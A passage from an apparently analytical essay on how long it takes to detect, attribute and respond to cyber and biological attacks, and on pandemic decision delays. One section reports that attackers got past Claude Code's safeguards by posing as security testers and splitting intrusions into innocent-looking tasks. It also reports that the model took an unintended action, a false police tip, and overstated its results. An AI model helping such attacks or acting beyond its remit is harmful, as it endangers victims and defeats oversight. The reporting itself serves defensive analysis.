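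Mandia told Congress that the victims "had no idea they had been compromised" until the police or a business partner notified them. He blamed part of the delay on companies' reluctance to share what they find, since disclosure can bring lawsuits and lower the share price. He suggested a confidential reporting scheme like one in aviation that lets people report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. GAO likewise found that agencies shared information slowly and with difficulty. According to The Record, Mark Warner, then vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intrusion would still have been undetected if FireEye had not come forward.

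The intruders used their access mainly for espionage, but GAO notes that they could have carried out far more destructive operations and may have kept some access that nobody has found. For months, they could have wiped the computers of nine federal agencies at once.

### Attacks that involve AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic spent ten days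 working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It made the case public on 13 November.

The group got past Claude's training by telling the model that its members worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and by dividing each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the group because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the group was sending thousands of requests, several per second, a rate no human operator could match.

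The report doesn't say when the campaign started, so it is unknown how long it went undetected, but the report does say how long individual steps took. In one example, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness, write an exploit and get in, with two to ten minutes of human attention. In another, it spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value. A median dwell time of 14 days or a ten-day investigation would be far too long to prevent thefts like these. There is also evidence that the group passed its access to other teams. If it did, banning its accounts did not remove everyone from the victims' networks.

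Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers somewhat. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

The hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026 had prepared for months, according to a Futurism report of November 2026 on Binance's own investigation. They held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the AI tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The FBI held North Korea responsible, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026).

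Binance was rich and had strong reason to watch for North Korean thieves, yet it did not recognise their preparations during the months when it could have prevented the theft.

In a smaller incident in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This was an unintended action rather than misuse, since nobody had asked the model to do harm. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's tests and internal work. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

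The harm was slight, but Anthropic took about two months to notice and report an action that mattered, even though it was running the model itself and could in principle have read everything the model did. No attacker was trying to hide anything, either. A complete record is evidently of limited use until a person or program examines the right part of it.

### What developers can see

When people use a model through its developer's own service, each request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can see what a user asks for, what the model replies, which commands it runs, how quickly requests arrive and which account sends them. It can also compare users. In the 2025 campaign, each of the 30 targeted organisations could see at most the part of the attack that reached its own network, whereas Anthropic could see that the same group was targeting all of them.

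Nobody can read all this traffic, so developers use automatic filters. A classifier is a program trained to recognise dangerous requests, and a probe looks for warning signs in the model's internal activity. People then investigate what these filters flag. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified for misuse related to cyber attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. CyberScoop reports that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic also said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

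These cases show that a developer can catch attackers, some of them well before a victim would have, but not what share of attackers it catches. Like Mandiant's dwell times, the 832 accounts leave out whatever went undetected. An attacker can also split the work among several companies' models, so that no developer sees the whole attack. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude.

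When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer receives no requests to monitor and has no account to ban. If the attacker rents computing power instead, the company that owns the machines may notice unusual activity but may not see what the model is doing. Detection then depends on the victims, as it did before AI. A group that expects a developer to be watching therefore has good reason to choose an open-weight model for privacy, even if it is somewhat weaker.

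The loss is more serious for biological attacks. A hacker eventually has to enter the victim's network and may leave traces there, but someone growing a pathogen in a private laboratory need not contact the victims until the release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Questions to such a model may be one of the few early signs of an attack, and if nobody sees them, the first sign will probably be the disease.

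### How a new pathogen comes to light

The oldest method of detection relies on doctors. An infected person has to become ill enough to seek treatment. The doctor then has to test for familiar causes, find none, and send a sample to a laboratory that can read the genetic material of an unknown microbe. Someone also has to realise that several such patients, perhaps in different hospitals, have the same disease. Doctors in Wuhan did this in December 2019, when they noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases.

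How many people are infected by then depends heavily on how severe the disease is. Suppose that an outbreak in a city of five million doubles every three days, that one infection in 100 causes unexplained pneumonia two weeks later, and that doctors raise the alarm after five such cases. Those five cases imply that about 500 people had been infected two weeks earlier. Since then the outbreak has grown 25-fold, to about 12,700 people, or 0.25% of the city. If one infection in ten is severe, doctors raise the alarm when about 1,270 people are infected. If only one in 10,000 is severe, more than a million people are infected by the time they do. This method would almost entirely miss a disease that causes no symptoms for years.

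Wastewater testing can detect a virus even if no infected person sees a doctor. Many viruses leave genetic material in the stools of infected people, sometimes before they feel ill or even if they never do, and one sample from a treatment plant can represent hundreds of thousands of residents. The usual test is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is cheap and sensitive, and health agencies use it to track polio and COVID-19. But the laboratory has to choose the stretch in advance, so although PCR can find a known virus in a new place, it will usually miss one that nobody has described.

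Untargeted (metagenomic) sequencing avoids this restriction by reading whatever genetic material is in the sample. Technicians concentrate the sewage, extract the genetic material and run it through a machine that reads hundreds of millions or billions of short fragments. A computer filters out the fragments that match known bacteria, food plants and people. It can search the rest for relatives of dangerous viruses, or for a familiar viral sequence joined to one that doesn't belong there, a possible sign of engineering. It can also compare samples from successive weeks to find the exponential growth that Gopal and colleagues would look for.

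Health officials would need to investigate any alarm from the computer, because sewage is full of unfamiliar but harmless viruses, most of which infect bacteria, and some of these will also become more common for a few weeks. Before closing an airport, officials would want to find infected people and establish whether the virus makes them ill. They could have the evidence for some time before they understood it, as the Justice Department did with its odd server.

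### What earlier warning would cost

Untargeted sequencing has trouble detecting outbreaks from sewage because hardly any of the genetic material in it comes from viruses that infect people. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) combines sequencing data from four studies with estimates of how many people were infected. It predicts that if 1% of the population caught COVID-19 in a week, between about one fragment in four million and one in 2.6 billion would come from the virus, depending on which study's methods the laboratory used.

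Suppose a laboratory needs 100 fragments of a new virus to raise the alarm, and sequencing costs $1,000 per billion fragments. To detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 when 0.1% of a city has caught it in the past week, a laboratory using the most sensitive method would have to read about four billion fragments a week, which would cost roughly $4,200. Covering 50 cities for a year would cost about $11 million, plus staff and transport. With the least sensitive method, the same coverage would cost nearly $7 billion.

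A society can detect an outbreak earlier by sequencing more, but the cost rises quickly. Detecting the virus at a tenth of the prevalence requires sequencing ten times as many fragments. If the outbreak doubles every three days, this gives only ten more days of warning, and another tenfold increase in sequencing would add another ten. Laboratories can reduce the cost by using probes that pull out the genetic material of selected viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimated that this would make detecting a virus like the one behind COVID-19 more than 20 times cheaper, but it works only for viruses that resemble the selected ones.

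Whether sewage testing or doctors detect an outbreak first also depends on how often the disease is severe. In the city of five million, sewage testing would detect the outbreak when 0.1% of people were newly infected in a week, or about 6,000 infections in total. If one infection in 100 is severe, doctors would notice at about 12,700 infections, only three days later. If one in ten is severe, they would notice about a week before the sewage laboratory. If one in 10,000 is severe, they would notice roughly three weeks after it. These estimates leave out the time that laboratories need to collect and process samples. If that takes a week, the outbreak will be five times larger when the result arrives.

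Sequencing is thus most valuable against diseases that spread widely before making many people seriously ill. Against a highly lethal one, getting hospitals to sequence samples from patients with unexplained illnesses would probably be a better use of the money. A country worried about both kinds of disease would need both systems.

All this assumes that the outbreak begins in a city with a monitoring station. If it begins elsewhere and takes a month to reach one, it will have doubled ten times and grown about a thousandfold. Many people, especially in poor countries, are not connected to a sewer. Testing wastewater from aircraft can cover many places from a few airports. If one traveller in 10,000 is infected, a plane with 300 passengers has about a 3% chance of carrying an infected passenger. An airport that tests 100 such planes a day would then sample about three with an infected passenger,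 though not every passenger uses the lavatory. This can detect a disease before it is common in the country of arrival, but by then it may be common where the passengers came from.

### Why attribution takes longer

Finding out who is responsible for an attack usually takes longer than finding the attack. One anomaly, such as a phone that an employee never registered, is enough to reveal an intruder. To identify them, investigators have to compare the intruder's methods with those of earlier attacks and consider whether someone is imitating a known group. A government that wants to accuse another publicly must also be confident enough to defend the claim, preferably without revealing its spies.

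FireEye suspected a foreign intelligence service early in its investigation because it could compare the traces with evidence catalogued from 17 years of earlier cases. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* lists careful data collection, specific keyword searches and the type of breach among the factors that led FireEye to Russia. According to GAO, the US government confirmed Russia's role in April 2021, four months after the discovery became public. GAO's report also covers a break-in through Microsoft's email software, which Microsoft disclosed in early March 2021. The White House blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security that July.

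Attackers can deliberately make the comparison harder. Yoder and colleagues found that the spies behind BRICKSTORM never reused an internet address or a copy of the program on a second victim. Google's analysts attribute the campaign to a group that others have equated with Silk Typhoon, but they do not currently consider the two the same. Investigators can identify an attacker much faster when it is already well known. In the Binance case, the FBI named North Korea within weeks.

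When a disease breaks out, investigators first have to establish whether it was an attack. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and about 750 people fell ill. Health officials recognised the outbreak within days, but initially suspected poor hygiene among food handlers. Investigators learned it was deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leader accused some of his former aides. A natural outbreak, a laboratory accident and a deliberate release can all look alike at first, and the pathogen's genetic sequence may not show which one occurred.

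Defenders can often limit the harm without knowing who caused it. FireEye's customers could remove the back door before anyone had formally accused Russia, and a vaccine works regardless of who released the virus. But defenders cannot arrest or deter an attacker they have not identified, and that attacker may try again. In the American anthrax attacks of 2001, the first known letters were postmarked 18 September. Officials announced the first case on 4 October, and the second batch was postmarked five days later. The FBI did not close its investigation until 2010.

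## How governments acted on pandemic warnings

After doctors or a laboratory find an outbreak, someone with authority still has to order a response. COVID-19 offers the best evidence on how long that decision takes, because official inquiries have obtained minutes, private messages and testimony from the people in charge. In the UK alone, 166 witnesses gave oral evidence about the four governments' decisions, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

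### From the first cluster to lockdown

| Date | Days since WHO learned of the outbreak | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 0 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan |
| 22 January 2020 | 22 | Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first meets |
| 23 January | 23 | China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | 30 | WHO declares an international emergency |
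| 2 March | 62 | British modellers warn of more than 500,000 deaths |
| 9 March | 69 | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 12 March | 72 | Britain asks people with a persistent cough or fever to isolate |
| 16 March | 76 | Britain advises everyone to keep their distance from others |
| 23 March | 83 | Britain announces a compulsory lockdown |

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), which reviewed the international response to COVID-19, credited doctors in Wuhan with spotting the cluster of cases quickly. But it judged the formal procedure for declaring an emergency "much too slow" for a fast-moving respiratory disease. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January, disagreed about whether this was an emergency, and did not recommend declaring one until a week later. Even then, the panel found, too many countries spent February 2020 waiting to see what would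 happen. The panel called it "a lost month", as UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* reports.

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the British inquiry, used the same phrase about her own country. Her *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* found that all four UK governments failed to speed up even though they knew that up to 80% of people might catch the virus in a reasonable worst case, and even though it had become clear that their system for testing and contact tracing was inadequate. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* adds that the Cabinet did not meet over the February school holiday, and that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee, that month.

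Some experts gave a clear warning in January. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, checked his view with two colleagues and then emailed Scotland's chief medical officer about the coming emergency. In a book extract included in the evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he recalls a polite reply assuring him that everything was under control.

How long Britain took to act depends on which warning counts as usable. The government advised social distancing 46 days after WHO's declaration and imposed a lockdown after 53. The delays were 14 and 21 days if measured from the modellers' report of 2 March, which the journalists Grey and MacAskill describe. Defenders of the government could count from 13 March instead. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear only by then that Britain had several times more cases than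 previously estimated. After that date, ministers took three days to issue advice and ten to make it compulsory. Most of the delay came before the evidence was overwhelming, when ministers had good reason to worry but could still hope that the advisers were wrong.

### What one week cost

The inquiry found that a lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. This matches the estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, by a team at Imperial College London.

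The team built a model in which simulated people of different ages catch the virus, become infectious, and recover or die, with care homes and hospitals modelled separately. They fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood samples from seven regions, then ran it again with the lockdown moved by a week. They estimated that 15,900 to 38,400 people would have died with an earlier lockdown, about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer than in the actual first wave. The team also warned that fewer infections in spring could have meant a larger second wave, unless the government had brought forward its autumn measures too.

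Critics doubt that the lockdown deserves so much credit. Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, used the dates of deaths to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. He concluded that fatal infections were falling before the full lockdown began, and that in Sweden they started to fall only a day or two later. This is a serious objection to the claim that only compulsion could have worked, but a weaker objection to acting earlier. If the milder measures of 16 March were enough to turn the outbreak round, introducing them a week sooner would also have saved many lives. Hallett herself thinks earlier measures might have made the lockdown shorter, or conceivably unnecessary.

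UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of other studies, in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. This adds to the doubt about how much compulsion achieved beyond what people were doing voluntarily, though an average over many places can hide a large effect where the outbreak was still growing fast. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports a broader complaint from the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled history.

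The criticism of the estimate's precision is fair. England did not lock down on 16 March, so no one can observe what would have happened if it had, and a single figure hides the threefold range around it. Other modelling nonetheless supports the general conclusion that timing matters most while infections are still rising. *Estimating time-dependent contact* simulated starting three lockdowns in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland one or two weeks earlier. In most cases, hospital admissions over the next 50 days fell substantially. The effect of starting the second lockdown one week earlier was unclear, and people had already been reducing their contacts before that lockdown began.

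### Why governments hesitated

Early evidence was poor. The modeller John Edmunds told Grey and MacAskill that the first data from China were sketchy, at a time when Chinese officials were denying that the virus spread between people. An official technical report, *Chapter 5* (2023), says the early modelling drew on "sparse, messy evidence". Britain also had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the scientists underestimated the spread and at first advised holding back restrictions.

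The advisers' handling of uncertainty lengthened the delay. On 11 February, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson said the government's modelling committee did not report such estimates in its consensus statement until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable results from several independent groups. Waiting for such results is normally good scientific practice, since one group can easily make a mistake. But Ferguson puts the doubling time in mid-March at about four days, and an outbreak growing at that rate becomes roughly 30 times larger in the 20 days from 11 February to 2 March.

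Officials also had reason to fear a false alarm, because they could expect an inquiry into the waste if they overreacted and might never be able to prove that they had prevented a pandemic. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and stopped after finding that the vaccine slightly increased the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysing illness. In 2009, WHO declared a pandemic of another swine flu, which turned out milder than many had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and gave it to fewer than one person in ten. European politicians accused WHO of exaggerating.

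Divided authority slowed the response further. Health policy in the United Kingdom belongs to separate governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, which needed to coordinate because people constantly cross the borders. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, records that the London government often invited the other three to COBR meetings with less than a day's notice. When the Welsh first minister asked for a weekly meeting, the London government's ministers for the other nations worried that regular meetings could be a "federalist trojan horse". Johnson thought it was constitutionally "a bit weird" for him to meet the other leaders regularly. In Northern Ireland, politically divided ministers agreed in October 2020 to four weeks of restrictions, although their advisers had called for six.

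Giving one person the final say did not prevent delay. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes ministers in London arguing for their own departments' concerns before the prime minister decided. This arrangement can be quick, but a prime minister who is slow to decide delays the response. The Welsh Cabinet instead decided mostly by consensus. In autumn 2020, it imposed a two-week lockdown 18 days after receiving advice that Wales needed further restrictions.

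Fear of economic harm affected small measures as well as lockdowns. Many low-paid workers could not afford to stay at home when infected, and scientists advised paying them to do so. Rishi Sunak, who ran the Treasury as chancellor, told the inquiry he was sceptical that such payments would make much difference. Yet Hallett cites studies from as early as July 2020 in which care homes that gave staff sick pay had lower rates of transmission. Delay can also harm the economy by prolonging lockdown. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* calculates that bringing in England's distancing and lockdown a week earlier could have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

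Finally, governments waited for one another. Hallett found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on the UK government to lead. The UK government relied on its own health department's assurances that the country was well prepared. Watching other countries can be useful. Italy's hospitals filled up before Britain's and showed what was coming. But a country has to act on such a warning before its own outbreak grows as large.

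The autumn of 2020 helps to separate these causes, because by then the evidence was much better. Scientists understood the virus, Britain could test far more people, and advisers had predicted a second wave for months. The British government still rejected a short lockdown in late September or early October, and imposed a longer one on 5 November. Poor evidence can explain much of the delay in February but very little of the autumn delay, so better forecasts alone would probably not have been enough.

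### When waiting is the right decision

Whether a government should act on an uncertain warning depends on how likely the warning is to be true and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *C* the cost of responding, and *D* the extra harm from responding a week late to a real threat. Suppose the government will learn in a week whether the threat is real.

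If it responds now, it pays C whether or not the threat is real. If it waits, it pays nothing for a false alarm, but C + D for a real threat. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p*(C + D), and responding now is better if

*p* > C / (C + D).

Harm that would occur either way cancels out.

Suppose a government judges that a month of unnecessary restrictions is as bad as 3,000 deaths. It faces a disease that, if real, quadruples every week. Acting in the first week would limit deaths to 1,000.

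| Week | Deaths if the government acts now | Deaths if it waits another week | Probability above which it should act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20% |
| 3 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 6% |

In the first week, waiting is reasonable unless the threat is more likely than not to be real. By the third week, the government should act even if it is 90% sure the alarm is false. A minister who still demands the first week's level of proof at that point is being reckless.

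Waiting is easiest to defend when the harm grows slowly or the next piece of evidence will settle the matter. In 1976, for example, no one had found swine flu spreading outside Fort Dix, so the government could have manufactured the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. It would have paid for the doses but avoided most of the medical risk. A government that expects to be just as uncertain in a week, and would then act on the same evidence, has little reason to wait.

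The threshold for acting also depends on the measure. Suppose that the expense of ordering test kits early counts as much as 30 deaths on the same scale, and that, if the threat is real, the kits would prevent 300 of the 3,000 extra deaths that would result from waiting in the first week. The government should order them if the threat has more than a 9% chance of being real, even though a lockdown would need 50%. So a government that is unsure about a lockdown in February can still buy tests, train people to trace contacts, and plan how a lockdown would operate. Hallett found that none of the UK's four governments had adequately prepared for a lockdown.

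The real decision is messier than this calculation. Ministers have to guess *p*, and they will disagree about how many deaths a month of closed schools is worth. If a government responds whenever the probability reaches 6%, about 94% of its responses at that threshold will be false alarms, even if it estimates the odds perfectly. Voters would have to put up with these false alarms in return for protection against the rare disaster.

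### Governments that did not wait

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day WHO learned of the outbreak. It opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, before it had a confirmed case. South Korea had four known cases on 27 January, when officials called in medical companies and urged them to develop tests. The government approved the first test about a week later. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 and South Korea about 900, compared with more than 70,000 in the United Kingdom.

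These were mostly cheap measures that made sense even at a fairly low probability of disaster. Both governments had also been caught unprepared by recent outbreaks. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a related disease, struck Taiwan in 2003, and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. Afterwards, South Korea changed its rules so that officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency. This form of preauthorisation left officials with one fewer decision to make in the critical weeks of 2020.

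The Independent Panel compared 28 countries, including the seven with the best results and the seven with the worst. The Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports that the panel concluded the pandemic had been preventable, citing the low death tolls of several countries that acted immediately after WHO's declaration. Two of them, Taiwan and South Korea, could also control arrivals more easily than most countries, because Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed. Their success shows that governments can decide quickly on limited evidence, but not that every country would have had the same results by copying them.

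Examples from Britain involve fewer such differences. In autumn 2020, Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures. Its cases grew more gradually than those in the rest of the UK, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. In 2021, after the Delta variant appeared, all four UK governments delayed lifting restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated first. Hallett accepts that they had learned from the earlier lockdowns. Experience can therefore help governments decide faster, though a society may not get that experience before a catastrophic attack.

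### Fast decisions and slow remedies

Vaccine developers decided faster than almost any government. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and government scientists settled on their vaccine's design. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, a week before Britain's lockdown.

The public had to wait much longer for a vaccine. Moderna's main trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, did not begin until 27 July, and it could not show whether the vaccine worked until enough of them had caught the virus naturally. The US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was ready. Britain had begun vaccinating people with a different product ten days earlier. Governments saved some time by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. That was a good decision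 under uncertainty, but the testing still took months.

The contrast is starker between the two largest outbreaks of Ebola, an often fatal disease. Guinea confirmed an outbreak in March 2014, and WHO announced it on the 23rd. In June, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity working in the region, said the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days after its announcement. By then, the affected countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. Internal documents later published by the Associated Press show that in June WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

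In 2026, WHO was far quicker. Officials announced an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo on 15 May, and WHO declared an emergency two days later, according to WKYU's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026). Its decision latency had fallen from 138 days to two. Yet the outbreak became the fastest-growing Ebola epidemic on record:

| Date in 2026 | Reported cases | Reported deaths |
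|---|---|---|
| 18 May | more than 330 (suspected) | at least 88 |
| 10 August | about 4,200 (confirmed) | more than 1,900 |
| 17 November | more than 11,000 | more than 5,400 |

The figures for May come from WKYU, those for August from Nibramich (2026), in *DRC*, and those for November from WHO (2026).

Health officials first traced Congo's Ebola outbreak to a health worker who fell ill on 24 April, but ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that it began in February. Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. The initial tests were designed for the more common types of Ebola and missed this one, Bundibugyo, whose genetic sequence differs by about 30%. Samples then had to travel through a conflict zone to more specialised laboratories.

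Once officials knew what they were facing, they had few remedies. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for Bundibugyo. Health workers were going unpaid and lacked protective equipment. By August, contact tracing was failing to keep up, as 60 to 70% of new patients had not been monitored as contacts of earlier patients. Prospect's *Ebola’s return is a warning the world should not ignore* (2026) also blames the United States for leaving WHO and dismantling programmes that had trained health workers and maintained supplies. Those cuts came before the outbreak and probably did more damage than a few extra days of debate in May would have done.

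WHO's declaration is also a rather weak decision, because it can prompt governments to send money and staff but does not itself treat patients or trace contacts. A defender with aligned AI could likewise declare an emergency within minutes and still have no countermeasures to deliver.

### Whether an attack would bring faster decisions

All these outbreaks were natural, or at least nobody responded to them as attacks. Governments may well move faster against an enemy. About an hour after the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, American aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. They grounded some 4,500 aircraft at great expense, without knowing how many more hijackings to expect. But they could see the attack on television. The equivalent in a pandemic would be a terrorist group announcing that it had released a pathogen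 and proving it, which would immediately raise the probability of a real threat to nearly 100%.

Knowing that a disease was released deliberately would also weaken some reasons to hesitate. Few voters would complain about the cost of stopping an enemy, and national leaders could use the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which play little part in ordinary health policy. An attacker would probably choose a deadlier disease than COVID-19, which killed about 1% of the people it infected in England early in the pandemic. A higher death rate makes delay more harmful, which lowers the threshold for acting. Yet the 2014 Ebola epidemic killed about 40% of known patients, and the world still took months to respond, perhaps because most of the danger seemed far away.

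The anthrax letters of 2001 show how misunderstanding a weapon can slow the response even to a known attack. On 15 October, a Senate employee opened a letter containing anthrax spores, and officials quickly tested people in the building and gave them antibiotics. But because officials did not think dangerous amounts of spores could escape from a sealed envelope, they did not close the Washington postal centre that had handled the letter until 21 October, and two postal workers died.

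An attacker can also try to make the decision harder. Releasing a disease in ten cities at once, rather than one, could leave defenders with about ten fewer days to act. Sending false threats first would make each later warning less credible. After the anthrax letters, American police had to deal with thousands of hoaxes and suspicious powders. Investigators may also want to keep evidence secret to catch the culprit, just when doctors elsewhere need to know what to look for.

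Governments have rehearsed such attacks. In May 2000, the US government held TOPOFF, an exercise that simulated a release of plague in Denver. Senior officials tried to make decisions in conference calls with dozens of people, which observers found slow and indecisive. A year later, in the Dark Winter exercise, former officials played the president's security council during a smallpox attack. They had vaccine for only about 12 million people, and had to argue about who should get it and how far the federal government could overrule the states. Both exercises are old, and the players knew nobody would die. But the arguments over scarce supplies and divided powers closely resemble those the British inquiry documented in a real pandemic.

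In 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise in which terrorists released an engineered monkeypox virus. In the scenario, 271 million people died within 18 months. The organisers chose that number, so it is not evidence of what would happen. Their recommendation that governments agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a response was more useful. Leaders could then debate the threshold before an emergency, when a week of argument would do no harm, but they would still have to act when the threshold was met, knowing that the alarm was probably false.

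## How long known weaknesses stay open

After someone decides to respond to an attack, the remedy still has to reach the machines or people that need it. For attacks on computers, the usual remedy is a patch, a change to a program that removes the flaw attackers use. Deployment delays are easier to study in computer security than in most other fields because developers date their patches and researchers can often scan the internet for machines that lack them.

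### From a report to a repaired machine

Several groups of people have to act, one after another, before a newly found flaw stops being dangerous.

| Step | Who controls it | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Whoever finds the flaw | Checking that it is real, finding the right person to tell |
| Fix | The program's developer | Few staff, other reports waiting |
| Test | The developer, then often the customer | Many versions and settings to try |
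| Release | The developer | Coordinating with other firms that use the same code |
| Install | The organisation that runs the program | Downtime, fear of breaking something, not knowing the program is there |

Someone who finds a weakness normally tells the developer privately and keeps the details secret, often for 90 days, so that the developer can release a patch first. The developer may be a company with paid engineers. But much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and a few volunteers often maintain each project.

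Releasing a patch also helps attackers find the weakness it fixes, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the developer changed. The patch therefore protects customers who install it, but for a while it increases the danger to those who don't.

PaperCut, a company whose software manages printing in schools and offices, went through these steps in public in August and September 2026. PaperCut (2026) warned customers on 27 August that attackers were exploiting its products, and issued an emergency patch at 2:10 the next morning, Australian time. It replaced this with a stronger patch the same evening. On 1 September it issued a third, partly because the earlier ones had broken some customers' logins. Fully tested versions followed on 10 September. A customer who installed every release updated the same server four times in two weeks.

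### Why organisations wait

Installing a patch often means switching a system off, which a shop can do at night but a hospital or chemical plant may not be able to do for weeks. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* notes that many institutions still schedule repairs around meetings and maintenance windows, and acknowledges that urgent patches can interrupt industrial processes. A manager will probably face no consequences for delaying a patch, but will have to answer the same day for a faulty one that stops a production line.

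Old equipment and software are harder to fix. A hospital scanner may contain a computer that only the manufacturer is allowed to change, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting it. PaperCut made no emergency patch for version 23 or earlier of its software, so customers running those versions had to upgrade before they could install the patch.

Some organisations don't know what technology they own. Eric Wenger of Cisco, which makes network equipment, told FedTech that American agencies must find out what they have before they can manage the risk. He also complained that suppliers of cloud services to the government may have to repeat a lengthy security approval to fix a flaw. Cisco would benefit from sales of replacement equipment, but both points are plausible.

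The organisation that has to install the patch also bears only part of the cost of a break-in. Suppose that installing a patch this week would cost a firm $20,000 in lost production, and that waiting a month carries a 1% chance of a break-in, which would cost the firm $500,000 and its customers and neighbours another $3 million. The firm waits because its own expected loss from waiting is only $5,000, even though the expected loss to everyone is $35,000 and it should therefore install the patch now. Better AI for defenders doesn't change this calculation unless it makes patching cheaper or someone makes the firm pay for the harm to others.

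### WannaCry and Log4j

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft issued a patch for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool it had obtained from the US National Security Agency for exploiting the flaw. WannaCry, a worm that used the same flaw, began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypted their files and demanded payment.

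The WannaCry worm disrupted at least a third of the hospital and other trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS), which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Britain's National Audit Office, in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), found that the NHS's computer agency had sent alerts in March and April telling local organisations to install the patch. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so outdated software explains only part of the failure.

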